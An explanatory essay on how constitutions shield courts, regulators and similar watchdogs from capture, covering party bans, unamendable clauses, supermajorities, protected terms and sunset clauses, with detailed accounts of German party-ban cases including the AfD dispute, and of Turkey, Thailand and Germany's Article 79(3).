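# Protecting courts, regulators and AI oversight bodies from those they check: party bans, unamendable clauses, fixed terms, supermajorities, vetoes and sunset clauses

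## What these devices protect and how they can fail

Courts, regulators, auditors and electoral commissions are checking institutions, meant to detect and reverse abuses or errors by others, often by the government of the day. Most of them depend on the people they check, because a government or its majority in parliament usually chooses their members, approves their budgets and writes the law that gives them their powers. Constitution-makers have devised ways to reduce this dependence, including bans on anti-democratic parties, constitutional clauses that nobody may amend, fixed terms of office, two-thirds voting rules, vetoes, and laws that expire on a set date. The same problem now arises for bodies that oversee companies developing artificial intelligence, since these bodies can come under the control of the government that appoints them or the industry they inspect.

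### A regulator with five seats

Suppose a regulator has five members, who decide by majority vote with a quorum of three. The government appoints and can dismiss them, parliament sets their budget every year, and an ordinary statute defines their powers. If the regulator starts to investigate a minister, a government with a majority in parliament has at least six ways to stop the investigation.

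A government can dismiss three of a regulator's five members and appoint friendlier ones. If dismissals would look bad, it can pack the board instead. Parliament raises the number of seats from five to nine, the government fills the four new ones, and one sympathiser among the original five completes the majority. The government can also leave seats vacant. If three terms run out and it names no successors, the remaining two members cannot take a valid decision, even though nobody has been fired. It can cut the budget until the regulator has no inspectors, even if all five members remain independent. Parliament can strip the regulator of powers, for instance by turning its power to fine into a power to recommend, or abolish it and give its work to a ministry.

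Dismissal and packing lead to capture, in which the government or industry that an institution is supposed to check controls it or has decisive influence over it. Capture can do more harm than abolition, because a captured regulator can still officially clear a minister of wrongdoing. *Guarantor Institutions* (Khaitan, 2021) argues more generally that a compromised constitutional watchdog may lend its legitimacy to destroying the rule it was meant to guard.

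Protection against one of the six routes does little to block the others. Removal protection, a rule that the government may dismiss members only for stated causes, doesn't stop it from packing the body or cutting its budget. Staggered terms, which end in different years, slow a takeover through ordinary appointments, but how much depends on how often seats open. If one seat on a five-member body opens every year, a new government can appoint a majority by its third year. If one opens every second year, a government with a four-year term fills only two.

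Vacancy works as a weapon only because of the default, that is, what happens in law if nobody acts. If the statute makes members leave on the last day of their term, a government can empty the board by doing nothing. If it lets them stay until a successor arrives, doing nothing keeps the old board in place. (That rule has its own abuse: a government that likes the current members can keep them on for years without asking anyone to confirm them.)

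### Six devices

Entrenchment means making a rule, or someone's hold on an office, harder to change than an ordinary law or decision. Five of the devices in the table entrench something. A sunset clause does the opposite by ending a law, power or agency on a set date unless somebody renews it.

| Device | What it fixes | Who must agree to change it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
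| Party ban | Which parties may compete for power | Usually a constitutional court, after another state body applies to it | Without a ruling the party stays legal; after a ban, the ban stays |
| Unamendable clause | The content of a constitutional rule | Nobody, by ordinary amendment; change takes a new constitution or a court that reads the clause narrowly | The rule continues |
| Supermajority | How large a coalition must be to change a law or fill a post | That larger majority | A law continues; a post stays empty unless the old holder may stay on |
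| Staggered and protected appointments | Who holds each seat, and until when | For one member, whoever may dismiss for a stated cause; for the scheme itself, often an ordinary majority | Each term runs out on its own date |
| Sunset clause | The date on which a law, power or agency ends | A majority willing to renew or extend it | It lapses |
| Distributed veto points | Which institutions must consent to a decision, or can cancel it | For a decision, every institution with a required consent; for the scheme, usually those who can amend the constitution | Where the rule requires consent, no decision; where it only allows cancellation, the decision stands |

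A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, which creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision. In a parliament of 100 seats, a two-thirds rule requires 67 votes to pass a measure, so 34 members can block it. Party bans rest on the doctrine of militant democracy, which holds that a democracy may restrict parties or people who use its freedoms to abolish it.

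Governments already use devices like these. Germany's Constitutional Court banned two parties in the 1950s. After 2010, Hungary's governing coalition used its two-thirds majority to pass laws that a later simple majority could not change. American presidents have long disputed whether a statute may stop them from dismissing regulators at will.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The classic explanation for why people in power would agree to such restrictions is precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A political community that knows it panics in emergencies, or punishes unpopular minorities when it is angry, might likewise bind itself while calm. The second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, by the political theorist Jon Elster, takes up this view of constitutions and traces the analogy back to Spinoza, who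 cited the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel, who could not repeal their own established laws. The example is awkward because in that story the king's officials draft an irrevocable decree as a trap for Daniel, and the king signs it, then finds he cannot save Daniel from the lions.

Elster defended the precommitment view in 1979 but later largely gave it up. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits this change to an objection from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that politicians only ever tie other people's hands. Elster finds the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old position, and adds that Ulysses also constrained others when he put wax in the rowers' ears.

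Lawmakers do sometimes bind themselves. In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), a defence of binding statutes, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule discuss the closing of American military bases. Members of Congress may all agree that some bases have to close, while each expects to give in to local voters when the base is in his or her own district. Handing the choice to an independent commission lets them all keep to the agreement. The binding was weak, since a majority could still repeal the scheme, and it worked on people who wanted roughly the same thing. A government that protects a regulator's members the month before it expects to lose an election is binding its successor, even if it describes this as binding itself.

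The oldest objection to entrenchment is that one generation has no right to bind another. Lawyers now speak of the "dead hand" of the past. Jefferson raised the objection in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), arguing that the "earth belongs in usufruct to the living", usufruct being the right to use property without owning it. He calculated from mortality tables that a majority of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no law should run longer than that.

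Madison replied, in a passage that Posner and Vermeule quote, that as each expiry date came near, rights that depend on positive law would become worthless, and those who wanted to revive the old rules would fight violently with those who wanted to reform them. This is a good argument against letting all laws expire together, but a weaker one against an end date for a single agency or surveillance power.

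The objection that the dead bind the living also needs adjusting for supermajority rules. One puzzle Stephen Holmes (1988) lists in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* is why a minority of one's fellow citizens should be able to prevent amendments to a constitution. Even if the people who wrote the two-thirds rule are dead, the 34 members who use it to block a change are alive and have their own interests.

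### Can a legislature bind its successors?

The usual legal rule in the United States is that one legislature may not bind the next, and the Supreme Court treats this as settled principle. Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later majority of 51 per cent could repeal the two-thirds clause first, by simple majority, and then the ban. To prevent this, the clause must also cover itself, so that repealing either the ban or the clause takes two-thirds. Anyone who drafts protections for a regulator faces the same problem, because a simple majority may be able to remove them if the protective clause is not itself protected.

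The case for allowing such statutes is that entrenching clauses are no more objectionable than sunset clauses, which nobody opposes. Ordinary laws last until somebody repeals them, which is already a compromise between stability and flexibility, and both kinds of clause depart from that default. Posner and Vermeule regard them as mirror images, since a sunset clause stops a later legislature from keeping a law by inaction and an entrenching clause stops it from ending a law by a simple vote.

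In their variation on the example, the first legislature tears up the park's smooth paths and lays gravel instead of passing a two-thirds rule. The later majority still cannot cycle there, because it will not pay for new concrete. They ask why the voting rule should be unlawful if the gravel is lawful. The comparison shows that every legislature burdens the next one, but it is less persuasive about the voting rule itself. A majority that cares enough about cycling can pay for concrete, while a majority of 60 in a 100-seat chamber has to win over seven opponents, who may refuse whatever it offers them.

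Regulators should worry more about evasion than Posner and Vermeule do. A later majority might leave the bicycle ban in force but order the park police to ignore cyclists and concentrate on litter. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts and other interpreters deal with evasion all the time and can recognise it. That is a fair answer for the bicycle ban, but it assumes an interpreter outside the government's control, and there may not be one if the constitutional court itself has been captured.

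### Entrenchment without any legal rule

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, law professors at New York University and Harvard, argue that lawyers look for entrenchment in too few places. They define it as anything that makes political change harder than it otherwise would or should be, which includes both legal rules and political facts. No special majority protects Social Security, the American public pension, but they argue that it is hard to cut because it created a large, organised group of people who defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended.

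The method can also be used to attack opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature weakened its electoral opponents without changing election law, by sharply cutting the collective bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly support Democrats. It exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

A law can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder last because people keep wanting them, and Levinson and Sachs do not count that as entrenchment. They identify two measures that scholars use. One compares how hard an arrangement is to change with how hard it would be for a current majority to change it through a more responsive procedure. The other compares how hard it is to change with how hard it was to create. The American Constitution is plainly entrenched by the first measure but may not be by the second, because adopting it also took broad agreement.

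The five-seat regulator's best protection may be the people who would miss it, such as investors who rely on its reports or journalists who use its data. A government can wear down that support without amending the statute. The regulator may also be someone's entrenchment strategy. One example from Levinson and Sachs is a coalition that fears losing power and so delegates wide authority over climate policy to a sympathetic agency.

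### Guarantor institutions

Since the 1990s, many constitutions have given watchdogs their own place alongside parliament, government and courts. The model is Chapter Nine of South Africa's constitution, whose list includes the Auditor-General, the Electoral Commission and the Human Rights Commission. *The New Fourth Branch* (Mark Tushnet, 2021) treats these bodies as a branch of government equal to the older ones. Tushnet (2020), in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, justifies them by a particular type of conflict of interest, such as that of politicians who write the election rules and are also candidates.

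Khaitan calls such bodies guarantor institutions and defines them more narrowly, as bodies that each provide a credible and lasting guarantee for one specific constitutional norm that powerful people have both reason and ability to frustrate. The opposition's rights need a guarantor, but a parliamentary majority's power to pass laws does not, because the majority will protect that power itself. A guarantor needs expertise, independence from those who would gain by breaking the norm, and accountability to those who would gain by keeping it, such as opposition parties and independent media. Many newer constitutions therefore give the opposition a significant say in appointments.

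Khaitan separates tasks that need only words from tasks that need staff and equipment. A court can annul a statute with a judgment, but an electoral commission has to count ballots and an auditor has to go through the books, so budget cuts weaken commissions and auditors sooner than courts. He also warns against protecting a norm in the constitution while leaving its enforcer under ordinary law, because a government that cannot change the right to free elections can then still abolish the commission that runs them. By his definition, an institution is a guarantor only if the constitution protects both the institution and the norm it enforces.

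Khaitan's paper is conceptual and leaves open whether any given guarantor is worth having. Even a protected body can decline into an ordinary agency, which he thinks has arguably happened to India's Central Information Commission. In case studies of anti-corruption bodies, electoral commissions and audit offices, Tushnet found that these bodies do not always protect democracy and sometimes undermine it.

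### The lock and whoever is inside

All of these protections share one weakness. They protect whoever holds the office when they take effect, and the legal text is the same for an honest auditor and a party loyalist. Khaitan openly accepts this in defining guarantor institutions, and counts Iran's council of guardians as one because it guarantees that country's commitment to an Islamic state.

In the same 100-seat parliament, suppose a coalition with 67 seats fills all five places on the regulator with its allies, gives them nine-year terms with protection from removal, and writes into the constitution that changing any of this takes a two-thirds vote. At the next election it falls to 34 seats. Its opponents hold the other 66, one short of the two-thirds they need to change the arrangement, even though every device is working as its drafters would wish. The second yardstick in Levinson and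 Sachs doesn't identify a problem either, because undoing the arrangement takes the same two-thirds majority as creating it did.

The new majority is largely left with the six options described at the beginning, such as dismissing the body's members, packing it, cutting its funding or abolishing it. It may have excellent reasons, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is rescuing the body or capturing it again, and the next government can cite the precedent. The merits of a device therefore depend on the particular case, and four questions cover most of the relevant details.

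1. Who can undo it? The answer may be a court, a simple majority, two-thirds of parliament, or nobody short of a new constitution. It matters a good deal whether the people the institution checks are among them.

2. At what cost? Some protections fall to a single vote that few people notice. Others take a public fight, a lost election or years of litigation, and a government may decide that the prize is worth it.

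3. What is the default? If appointments stall or a renewal vote never comes, either the institution carries on or it stops, and one side will usually prefer that outcome to a bargain.

4. How can a captured institution be recovered? There may be a lawful route, such as a renewal date, a court with different appointers or a removal procedure that works against real misconduct. If there is none, the country has to wait for the terms to expire, which for the regulator above takes up to nine years and then still requires somebody to agree on the successors.

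## Party bans in Germany

Most protections for courts and regulators assume that the people who want to capture them may one day govern. A party ban tries to keep those people out of government. The theory behind it comes from Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer from Munich who left Germany after the Nazis took power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), he described fascism as a technique for winning power rather than a set of ideas. The technique depended on what democracies gave everyone, such as free speech, the right to assemble and seats in parliament. A fascist party could use these to gain office and then take them away from everybody else.

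Loewenstein thought democrats were helping their enemies by insisting on equal rights even for parties that would abolish those rights. He surveyed the laws that European states had recently passed against private militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and urged other democracies to copy them, even if that meant suspending some fundamental rights. He was willing to call the result "authoritarian" democracy.

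Weimar Germany had more means of defending itself than this account suggests. The authorities banned the Nazi party after Hitler's failed putsch of November 1923, and Bavaria let him refound it fifteen months later. Loewenstein also said much less about who should decide which parties are enemies, and a government with that power can use it against an ordinary rival. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, gives the decision to a court.

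### The procedure under Article 21

Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it is working to weaken or get rid of the "free democratic basic order", or to put the Federal Republic's survival at risk. The federal government, the Bundestag (the directly elected chamber of parliament) and the Bundesrat (the chamber where the state governments sit) can each ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a nationwide party. The Bundestag needs a simple majority to apply, and the Bundesrat needs 35 of its 69 votes.

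None of the three has to apply for a ban. In *Only a Vigilant Democracy Can Be a Resilient Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the Würzburg law professor Kyrill-Alexander Schwarz argued that their discretion narrows as the evidence against a party grows. He thinks they may at some point have a duty to act, but no court can enforce it.

The case goes to one of the court's two senates, which has eight judges. After giving the party a chance to respond, the judges decide whether the application is strong enough to go further. If it is, they hold a hearing and take evidence. A decision against the party needs the votes of two-thirds of the senate's members, or six judges, so three can block a ban.

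The judges take the free democratic basic order to mean human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and a party that opposes any one of these counts as opposing the order. To be banned, a party must be working towards its aims in a planned way and not just hold hostile opinions, although it need not use violence or break any criminal law. Since 2017 the court has also required weighty, concrete signs that the party might succeed.

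If the application succeeds, the court dissolves the party, forbids substitute organisations and may confiscate its property. The party's members of the Bundestag lose their seats, and anyone who keeps the organisation going commits a crime. The court can also ban only an independent part of a party. If the application fails, the applicants can try again only with new facts.

The applicants are kept separate from the judges mainly because they are the party's competitors. A government that could both accuse and convict could easily remove its opposition. German interior ministers do have this power over ordinary associations, which can then go to court. A court that could open cases on its own would be choosing targets among the politicians whose parties elect its judges. Under Article 21, politicians must take public responsibility for the accusation but do not control the ruling. Until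 the court has ruled, the state cannot discipline a civil servant merely for belonging to the party.

The separation is weaker for evidence, much of which comes from the domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV). Schwarz asks how independent the BfV can be when it is subordinate to the Interior Ministry and takes its instructions. The minister, who usually belongs to a rival party, also sits in the cabinet that decides whether to apply for a ban. In OVG NRW's *Urteil vom 13. Mai 2024* (2024), a judgment on the surveillance of the party Alternative for Germany, the higher administrative court in Münster somewhat limited the BfV's discretion. It held that the BfV must observe a party once there are factual signs of anti-constitutional efforts, and may choose only the means and intensity.

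### Two bans and two failed applications

The Socialist Reich Party was the easiest case. Former Nazis founded it in 1949, and in May 1951 it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. The federal government applied for a ban that November. Eleven months later, in October 1952, the court dissolved the party and cancelled its parliamentary seats after finding that its programme, internal structure and personnel resembled those of the Nazi party.

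The government applied to ban the Communist Party in the same month of 1951, but the court did not ban it until August 1956, almost five years later. By then the party's share of the vote had fallen from 5.7 per cent in 1949 to 2.2 per cent in 1953, and it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. The court held that a party with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future could still be banned if it took an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the existing order.

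The effects reached well beyond the party's leaders. Alexander von Brünneck, in *Politische Justiz gegen Kommunisten in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1978), estimated that prosecutors opened about 125,000 investigations against suspected communists between 1951 and 1968 and won some 6,000 to 7,000 convictions. The ban was never lifted, but in 1968 the authorities tolerated a new communist party with a slightly different name.

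The next target was the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which all three bodies applied to ban in 2001. It then emerged that roughly one in seven members of the NPD's federal and state executive boards had been paid informants for the intelligence services, and that the applications quoted some of them. The judges could no longer be sure which statements came from the party and which from people the state was paying, or whether the state could learn of the party's defence through them.

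In March 2003, three of the seven judges on the case held that the informants had made a fair trial impossible, while four wanted to continue. Continuing counted as a decision against the party and needed six votes under the two-thirds rule, so the case ended without a ruling on the NPD's aims. The rule protected a party that the court later found unconstitutional, but any opposition party would want the same protection against spies on its board.

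The Bundesrat applied for a ban again in December 2013, this time alone, after the intelligence services had withdrawn their informants from the party's leadership. In January 2017 the judges found unanimously that the NPD's aims were unconstitutional, because it wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and denied equal dignity to everyone else. They still refused to ban it, because they considered it too weak to achieve those aims. The party had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election, had fewer than 6,000 members and no longer sat in any state parliament. The judges expressly abandoned the court's earlier view that a party can be banned regardless of its prospects of success.

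The judges also remarked that parliament could create milder sanctions, and it did so within six months. An amendment to Article 21 lets the court exclude a party from public funding if it is oriented towards the same forbidden aims, whether or not it could achieve them. The three bodies applied in 2019, and on 23 January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. The party was already too small to receive direct subsidies, so it mainly lost tax advantages. Unlike a ban, the exclusion lapses unless the applicants ask for an extension.

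Schwarz warns against treating the loss of state funding as an easy substitute for a ban, since the conditions are nearly the same. A ban also requires that the party have some prospect of achieving its aims, but a large party will meet that requirement anyway, so for such a party the difference is even smaller.

### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) began in 2013 as a party opposed to the euro. In the federal election of February 2025 it came second, with 20.8 per cent of the vote and 152 of 630 seats. The BfV had treated it as a suspected extremist organisation since 2021, and on 2 May 2025 raised it to the highest level, "confirmed right-wing extremist". The BfV's main reason was the party's prevailing idea of the German people as a community of descent, according to VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische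 Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), a press release from Cologne's administrative court. The BfV argued that the party used this idea to agitate against migrants and Muslims and so violated their dignity. It refused to publish its 1,108-page report.

The AfD sued three days after the announcement. On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court ordered the BfV not to classify, treat or publicly describe the party as confirmed extremist until the court decides the main case. The judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD are working against the free democratic basic order. But they did not think these efforts shaped the party enough to give it an anti-constitutional tendency overall, as Volksstimme's *Keine Beschwerde gegen AfD-Entscheidung im Eilverfahren* reported. The evidence they accepted included demands to ban minarets and the Muslim call to prayer (Shelton and Hallam, 2026, *German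 intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*). On a summary examination, they could not establish that such positions dominated the party.

The Interior Ministry decided not to appeal. The AfD remains a suspected case, so the BfV may watch it covertly and use informants, the practice that caused the first NPD case to fail. The hearing in the main case is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

In October 2026, also in interim proceedings, Lower Saxony's higher administrative court ruled more severely on the AfD's branch in that state, allowing the state's intelligence service to keep it at the highest level of observation. taz's *Niedersachsens AfD bleibt rechtsextrem* reported that the judges found that the branch systematically degrades Germans with a migrant background and aims to set aside the protection of human dignity. The two rulings are compatible because one concerns a single branch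 and the other the whole party. Five states classify the AfD as confirmed extremist.

Only the Constitutional Court decides on bans, and it would have to reach its own view of the evidence, whatever the BfV calls the party. The AfD's lawyer, Ralf Höcker, therefore went too far when he claimed after the Cologne order that a ban was "off the table". Politically, though, the Cologne case has become a condition for seeking a ban. Brandenburg's interior minister, Jan Redmann of the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU), rejected proceedings, saying that not even the first step, classifying the federal party, had been completed, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026).

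The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a private organisation that brings court cases to defend civil rights, tried to fill the gap. In June 2026 it announced in *After a year-long review, our findings are in* that an application to ban the AfD would in all likelihood succeed. Its eight experts worked for more than 13 months and used only public sources, which avoids the problem with informants. The material included 77,000 parliamentary documents, 55,000 press releases and 2.9 million social media posts, according to DW's *German lawyers* (2026). Two constitutional law professors reviewed the work and approved its method and its openness to different outcomes.

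The report's two main arguments are that an AfD government would violate the dignity of Muslims, Germans with a migrant background, asylum seekers, trans people and non-binary people, and that the party wants to use criminal law against its political opponents. Alice Weidel, now the party's co-leader, promised in 2019 to make sure Angela Merkel ended up in court, and another AfD politician spoke in 2022 of a "feisty" justice minister and prosecutor who would pursue Merkel and her successor.

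A court might dismiss the AfD's threats to put opponents on trial as bluster, since such threats are common in politics. Bijan Moini, who led the project, answers that the AfD wants prison sentences for lawful decisions on migration, the pandemic and Ukraine. Even if he is right about the speakers, the judges would still have to decide whether they speak for the party, and the BfV lost on that point in Cologne.

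Weidel dismissed the report as AI-generated because the team had used an AI model, Claude Opus, to analyse some statements, though according to the report a human checked those analyses. Her objection is weak because anyone can look up the statements. Critics could more reasonably point out that the GFF's founder and secretary general is a Green politician, although 20,000 private donors paid for the work and most of the board are lawyers or law professors.

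By 3 December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD. The centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left wanted the federal and state governments to start preparing, but the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, mostly did not. A proposal for a joint working group to assess the evidence did not reach the official agenda of the interior ministers' conference that week, according to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, repeated at the conference that one should want to govern the AfD away, not ban it away.

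Neither camp is united. Deutschlandfunk's *Nach FAZ-Beitrag zu Tillschneider* (2026) reported that Karin Prien, a CDU minister in the federal government, called for further steps towards proceedings in November. On the other side, n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reported that the SPD defence minister Boris Pistorius and the Green state premier Cem Özdemir want the court to examine the matter but do not expect it to ban the whole AfD. A May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* found 47 per cent of respondents against a ban and 38 per cent in favour.

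The Bundesrat looks like the most likely applicant. When the Bundestag last considered the question, in January 2025, only 124 of its 733 members favoured an application. Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl of the SPD, wants to go through the Bundesrat and claims that the CDU premiers of Schleswig-Holstein and North Rhine-Westphalia are open to it, according to Presse Augsburg's *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen*. A state usually abstains in the Bundesrat when its coalition partners disagree, and an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Weidel herself expects an application in 2027.

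### Too small to ban, then too large

Under the 2017 ruling, a party can be too small for the court to ban. A party can also become too large to ban for political reasons, and the AfD may have done so. In September 2026 it won more than 43 per cent of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, and its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, was to stand for election as state premier on 8 December. It also led national polls. Deutschlandfunk's *Hamburgische Bürgerschaft für umgehende Prüfung eines AfD-Verbots* (2026) reported that Hamburg's interior senator, Andy Grote, who supports examining a ban, conceded that one would be an "enormous test" for the political system. A ban would cancel the seats of a party that one in five voters chose in 2025.

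Size explains only part of the difficulty. The AfD entered the Bundestag in 2017 with 12.6 per cent of the vote, surely enough to meet the requirement that a party might succeed in its aims, but applicants lacked evidence about the party as a whole. The BfV did not list it as a suspected case until 2021, and by the time the agency was certain, in 2025, the party had far more voters. Proceedings add further delay. The second NPD case took three years, so the court might not decide an application filed in 2027 before the federal election due in early 2029.

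While a party is small, its rivals have little reason to spend years on a lawsuit, and once it threatens their seats, applying to ban it looks self-serving. There can be a right moment, as with the Socialist Reich Party, which was popular enough to be dangerous and barely hid its aims. But a party that has read the 2017 judgment will word its programme more carefully.

Governments have meanwhile started to protect individual institutions against the AfD, which has not been banned. The interior ministers used to decide unanimously, which would let one AfD minister block any decision, but now they need the agreement of only 13 of the 16 states. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would allow the intelligence services to restrict cooperation with a particular state if it endangers vital security interests. Thuringia's interior minister, Georg Maier, pointed out that the AfD already sits on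 the committee that oversees Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence service, which has the party under observation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

Such rules can also affect people other than their original target. According to dpa-AFX, Dobrindt defended ending the unanimity requirement by citing both the AfD and a possible future interior senator from Berlin, where the Left, the Greens and the SPD were negotiating a coalition.

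### Turkey and Thailand

In Turkey, too, one body applies for a party ban and another decides. In March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the governing Justice and Development Party, or AKP, as a centre of anti-secular activity. The party had won 47 per cent of the vote the year before. Six of the eleven judges voted to close it. Until 2001 that simple majority would have been enough, but the rules now required seven votes, and the court instead halved the party's state funding for a year.

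The court had already closed two Islamist predecessors of the AKP, the Welfare Party in 1998 and the Virtue Party in 2001. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the first closure, but many critics saw both as a way for secular judges and generals to overrule elections. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected in 2009 that a prosecutor could start such a case without the consent of any elected body.

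In 2010 the AKP won a referendum on constitutional changes that, among other things, raised the number of judges on the court to 17. Adding seats is the same packing method described for the five-seat regulator. In 2021, with the AKP still in power, the chief prosecutor applied to close the HDP, a pro-Kurdish opposition party.

In Thailand, the Move Forward party promised to soften the law against insulting the monarchy and came first in the 2023 election, with 151 of 500 seats. The Constitutional Court ruled in January 2024 that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and the Election Commission then asked the court to dissolve the party. On 7 August the judges did so unanimously and barred the party's executives from politics for ten years. The European Union called the decision a setback for democratic pluralism.

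The Thai judges needed the Senate's approval to be appointed, and the former military rulers had picked the senators who served until 2024. Those senators had also kept Move Forward's leader from becoming prime minister. Requiring a separate body to apply for a ban gives little protection when the same establishment backs both that body and the court. The Thai test was also much looser than the German one, since a proposal to amend an ordinary law counted as an attack on the constitution.

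### What happens after a ban

Evidence on the effects of bans is thin, because states ban few parties and never at random. *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?* (Tim Bale, 2007) compares cases from Turkey, Spain and Belgium, and Bale concluded that bans need not backfire. *Parties in Chains* (Matthias Basedau and Anika Moroff, 2011) examines bans on ethnic and other identity-based parties in Africa, and Basedau and Moroff found hardly any general pattern in what followed. Both studies cover few cases, which differ in many other ways.

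There is better evidence on what legal action does before a verdict. In *The Good, the Bad and the Voter*, Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese (2015) used surveys of Dutch voters to study a Dutch court's decision in January 2009 to have the politician Geert Wilders prosecuted for hate speech. They estimated that the decision immediately raised support for his party by between one and five percentage points. Nobody was trying to ban the party, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of dissolution. But it is relevant to the years between an application for a ban and the judgment, when the accused party can still campaign and gain sympathy.

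Banned parties often come back under another name. Czechoslovakia, one of the democracies whose defensive laws Loewenstein discussed, forced its German Nazi party to close in 1933. Two years later a new party, which had absorbed many of the old one's supporters, won about two-thirds of the German minority's vote. In Turkey, Welfare won 21 per cent of the vote in 1995. After it was closed, Virtue won 15 per cent in 1999, and after Virtue was closed, the AKP won 34 per cent in 2002. The first closure may have hurt the movement and the second may have helped it, but the AKP also benefited from a severe economic crisis and had moderated its programme. In Thailand, Move Forward succeeded a party that the court had dissolved in 2020, and within days of Move Forward's own dissolution its remaining members of parliament had joined another party.

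West Germany's far right stayed weak after the Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952. The party's closest rival, the German Reich Party, won only 3.8 per cent in Lower Saxony in 1955. The ban probably helped, but so did rapid economic growth and the willingness of conservative parties to take in former Nazis. The Socialist Reich Party had also won fewer than 400,000 votes in Lower Saxony, while more than ten million people voted for the AfD in 2025. Turkey's Welfare Party and Thailand's Move Forward, which had both come first in a national election, are closer to the AfD in size. Their politicians were able to regroup quickly after the parties were banned. German law forbids substitute organisations, so if the AfD were banned, the state would have to decide, case by case, which new parties were the AfD under another name.

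## Unamendable clauses in Germany, India and Honduras

A hostile party that no court bans may one day have the votes to rewrite the constitution. In Weimar Germany, a two-thirds vote could change any part of the constitution. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The Basic Law's drafters responded with Article 79(3), which protects certain principles from amendment by any majority.

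### What Article 79(3) covers

An amendment to Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. Under Article 79(3), even that majority cannot change the division of the federation into states, their participation in principle in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 covers human dignity, human rights and the rule that basic rights bind every branch of the state. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. It also separates legislative, executive and judicial power and binds all three to the law.

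Germany's clause protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, but not the articles between them. Parliament can therefore amend basic rights such as free speech or property, unless the change would also violate dignity or another listed principle. The clause requires Germany to have states but doesn't guarantee the survival of any particular state, such as Bremen. It doesn't mention the Constitutional Court or how politicians choose its judges. Article 20 can be read to require an independent judiciary, but a majority that only wanted to add seats to the court could argue that doing so left every protected principle intact.

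The Constitutional Court enforces the clause. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask it to review an amendment, and individuals can complain that an amendment violates their own rights. The court has never annulled an amendment for violating the clause.

In December 1970, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was two votes short of striking down a constitutional amendment. The amendment, passed in 1968, allowed the state to intercept letters and telephone calls without telling the people concerned, and to replace court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. Five of the eight judges upheld it. They held that parliament may modify the principles listed in the unamendable clause for good reason as long as it does not abandon them, and that the substitute body had to be independent and as effective as a court. The three dissenters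 thought that secret surveillance without access to a judge treats a person as a mere object of the state, and that the clause should also stop gradual erosion of the principles.

Later rulings followed the majority's approach. In 1996 the court held that parliament could restrict the right to asylum and could even have abolished it. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that let the police bug private homes, but interpreted it as barring them from ever recording a core of private life. It also struck down much of the law implementing the amendment. Two judges would have annulled the amendment too.

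The judges have also limited the clause's role in party bans. When they refused to ban the NPD in 2017, they held that a party may campaign for a monarchy or a centralised state, although no amendment could introduce either. Silvia Suteu (2024), in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, cites a commentator who finds this result "stunning". She also reports doubts about the subsequent party-funding amendment, which might breach the unamendable principle of democracy because it treats parties unequally. The court rejected that argument when it excluded the NPD from funding.

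All these amendments came from governments that accepted democracy. The clause may have discouraged worse proposals, but no German court has yet had to use it against a majority that wanted to get rid of the court.

### Repeal the clause first, then the principle

Unamendable clauses have become more common. Yaniv Roznai (2017), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, counted them in 17 per cent of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, describes drafters using them to protect whatever they consider fundamental to a political deal, such as human rights, an official religion or a limit on presidential terms.

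Most of these clauses protect a list of principles but do not expressly forbid their own repeal. A majority can therefore repeal the clause first and then amend the principles.

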